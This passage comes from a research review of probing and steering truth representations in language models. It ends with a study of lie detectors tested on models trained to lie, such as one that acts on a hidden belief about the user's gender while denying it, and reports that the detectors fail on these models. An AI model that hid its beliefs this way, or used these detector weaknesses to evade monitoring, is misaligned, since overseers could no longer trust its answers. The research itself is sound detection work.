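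The reverse hybrid, which took the first 12 layers of Apertus from the fine-tuned model and the other 20 from the base model, answered perfectly. The base model's later layers could evidently use the truth value once earlier layers supplied it in a suitable form. This makes it less likely that the base model had already computed the truth value and its later layers misread it. Fine-tuning may instead have improved the step that combines "not" with the rest of the sentence, which would also explain why the probes trained on plain statements stopped giving reversed readings. The base model's fault would then differ from the one in *How Language Models Process Negation*, where late attention heads push the prediction back towards the un-negated answer.

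The second method is activation patching. Laubrock ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model, at one layer and for one group of tokens. The effect is the share of the fine-tuned model's improvement in $d'$ that the base model gains from the copied activations.

In OLMo 2, activations at the statement transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, even though all other tokens and all later layers came from the base model. The statement's share fell to zero by layer 20. By layer 16, the tokens after the statement, which contain the instruction to answer with one word, transferred 97%. In Apertus, the statement never transferred more than 23%, while the tokens after it transferred 96% as early as layer 10. The highest share for the statement was 45% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

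The question came before the statement in the prompt, so the models processed each statement with the question already in context. Putting the statement first gave the same contrast between OLMo 2 and Apertus. Fine-tuning therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even before a question appears. A belief probe usually reads the end of a statement with no question attached, so it might detect the repair in OLMo 2 but miss most of it in Apertus.

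These experiments used only 100 pairs. They show where the difference between two versions sits at a given layer, but not which component produced it. They also do not meet Harding's test for misrepresentation. Copying activations into the Apertus base model corrects its answers, but it replaces all the information in those activations, not just a truth value.

### Pushing a statement from false to true

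Moving an activation along a single direction is more selective. To find which activations to move, Marks and Tegmark first gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt that said "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the last word and full stop of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, which already encode the answer. They chose the group at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole statement but not yet produced an answer.

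They took truth directions from probes trained on other topics and added them to these activations for false statements about Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one. Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over a set of statements. The effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}} .$$

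The effect is 0 if the shift does nothing, and 1 if the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The table shows it for logistic regression (LR) and for the difference between the average true and false activations (DA).

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, LR | 13B, DA | 70B, LR | 70B, DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
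| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Numbers, "larger" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can change whether the model labels a statement about Spanish vocabulary true or false, so the model must use something represented along that direction. The effect was stronger in every column when the direction was also learned from negated statements about cities, as we would expect if the negated statements remove part of the association feature from the direction.

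Including statements with "smaller" had the opposite effect in the 13B model, although it made the probes more accurate on Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark don't explain this. It may be because statements with "larger" and "smaller" separate in opposite directions in the 13B model, so averaging them cancels most of the difference. In the 70B model they separate in the same direction, and including "smaller" hardly changed the effect.

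Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses a probe's direction. In the 13B model, the logistic regression (LR) and DA probes classified statements about Spanish words with similar accuracy, but their directions from affirmative statements about cities had effects of 0.13 and 0.77, respectively. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from features that overlap with truth. This helps it classify statements, but adding the tilted direction to an activation may not produce one that resembles the activation of a true statement.

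The last row is the most troubling because probes for likelihood classified true and false statements poorly overall, yet the DA version of their direction had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model. Likelihood and truth are closely correlated among the Spanish statements, so a shift in one may easily act as a shift in the other. However, truth directions had a clear advantage when the researchers pushed true statements towards false. In the 70B model, every truth direction had an effect of at least 0.89 in this test, compared with 0.27 for the likelihood direction.

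The experiment doesn't meet Harding's requirement to leave other properties unchanged, and because all the shifted statements were affirmative, it can't distinguish truth from association. Applying the same shift to negated statements could distinguish them. Under either explanation, the shift should make "TRUE" more likely for affirmative statements. For negated statements, it should make "TRUE" more likely if the model reads truth from the direction, but less likely if the model reads association and processes "not" later.

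Laubrock pushed the activations of negated statements along a direction at the last token of the prompt. This moved the answers of the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus more than control directions did, but had no clear effect in their base versions. The direction came from negated statements alone, so it has the same ambiguity as the perfect probes. In the fine-tuned models, it also coincided with the direction along which the answers themselves varied, so Laubrock counts the result only as a consistency check.

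### Does truth carry over from one statement to the next?

Tracking truth might be more useful to a model for predicting ordinary text than for giving verdicts when asked, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. The transformer first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of later tokens.

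If a model uses truth in this way, whether it represents a statement as true should depend on the statements before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by giving models a premise followed by a hypothesis. For example, the premise might be that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of a picture, and the hypothesis might be "The children are wet". They negated the premise by changing "correct" to "incorrect". The table shows the average probability that logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, trained without any premises, assigned to hypotheses that follow from the original premise.

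| Before the hypothesis | Science facts, probe | Pictures, probe | Pictures, model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise called correct | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Premise called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The probes clearly respond to context, but they handle negation badly. If a premise implies a hypothesis, learning that the premise is false can't make the hypothesis more likely. Yet in all three columns, denying the premise raised the probe's output for the hypothesis. With science facts, the model may be relying on its own knowledge that the premise is true, even when the text calls it false. It has no such knowledge about a picture it has no access to, yet in that case the denied premise raised the probe's output slightly more than the affirmed one. The model's own answers show the same pattern, so the probe's output may well accurately reflect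 the model's mistake.

On the science facts, random characters or an unrelated statement in place of the premise shifted the probe's output about as much as the real premise did. Training the probe on texts that included premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that of the real premise.

Schouten and colleagues then moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B and measured the effect on the hypothesis. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. If later tokens had merely copied part of the edited activation, both kinds of hypothesis would have moved towards "false". The model therefore seems to use the premise's position along the direction when it evaluates the hypothesis.

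However, they measured the hypothesis's truth value along the same direction they had used to edit the premise, not through the model's answers. The result shows that one truth value can influence another inside the model. Marks and Tegmark's experiment links truth values to the model's output, but only for affirmative statements and only when the prompt asks for a verdict.

### Which quantity deserves to be called a belief?

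When a model reads "The city of Bokaro is not in China", its activations may encode whether Bokaro and China belong together, how likely the sentence is, whether it is true and, at the end of a prompt, which answer the model is about to give. The model might use all of these, so showing that it uses one of them isn't enough to identify that one as its belief.

The upcoming answer affects the output most directly, but it is the worst candidate for the model's belief. If it were the belief, a model could never answer against its beliefs, and a probe would reveal nothing beyond the answer itself. Association may well drive the Apertus base model's answers to negated statements, but it gives a sentence and its negation the same reading, so it fails the coherence standard.

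The Apertus base model is better described as having accurate beliefs about where cities are but failing to apply them to negated sentences. Its answers to the plain statements were almost perfect, with a $d'$ of at least 4.38. A researcher who wants to learn where the model thinks Bokaro is should therefore use the plain statement. The negated statement is still useful for checking whether a probe reads truth or association.

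A direction should meet two requirements to count as the model's judgment of a sentence. It should give correct readings for both affirmative and negated sentences at the layer in question, and moving activations along it should change the model's inferences and recommendations as well as its true-or-false verdict. The general truth direction in the middle layers of more capable models is the best candidate. It meets the first requirement for simple statements, but there is still little evidence that it meets the second.

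### Detectors on models with verified beliefs

The most practical reason to read a model's beliefs is to find out when it says something it doesn't believe. *Did you lie?*, Cooney's study of models trained to lie, establishes beliefs partly through their effects on other tasks, which is stronger evidence than a true-or-false verdict. One model learned to treat its user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form "allée", but when the user asked directly about their gender, it denied having any information about it. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, the versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78% of the time.

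Cooney compared each detector's balanced accuracy on these models with its accuracy on ordinary models that a prompt had told to lie.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations, averaged over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

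The detectors seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney also tested models that were prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were near chance on these models too, so they don't seem to generalise to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training weakened the signal this probe reads.

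The Apollo probe performed worse partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, even though the threshold no longer separated them.

The form of the lies may matter too. The honest comparison questions ask, for example, whether the model knows the user's age. It doesn't, so its honest answers are likely to be denials as well, and a detector can't succeed by treating denials as lies.

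All three detectors respond to signs that a reply resembles the lies in their training data, rather than to the hidden belief that the user is female. Those signs can change while the belief stays the same. A probe for the belief itself might be more reliable, but the researcher would have to know which belief to look for.

Cooney had to verify the models' hidden beliefs, so the study could include only models that revealed them in their written reasoning. It therefore did not test probes on models that never write their beliefs down, where a working probe would be most useful.
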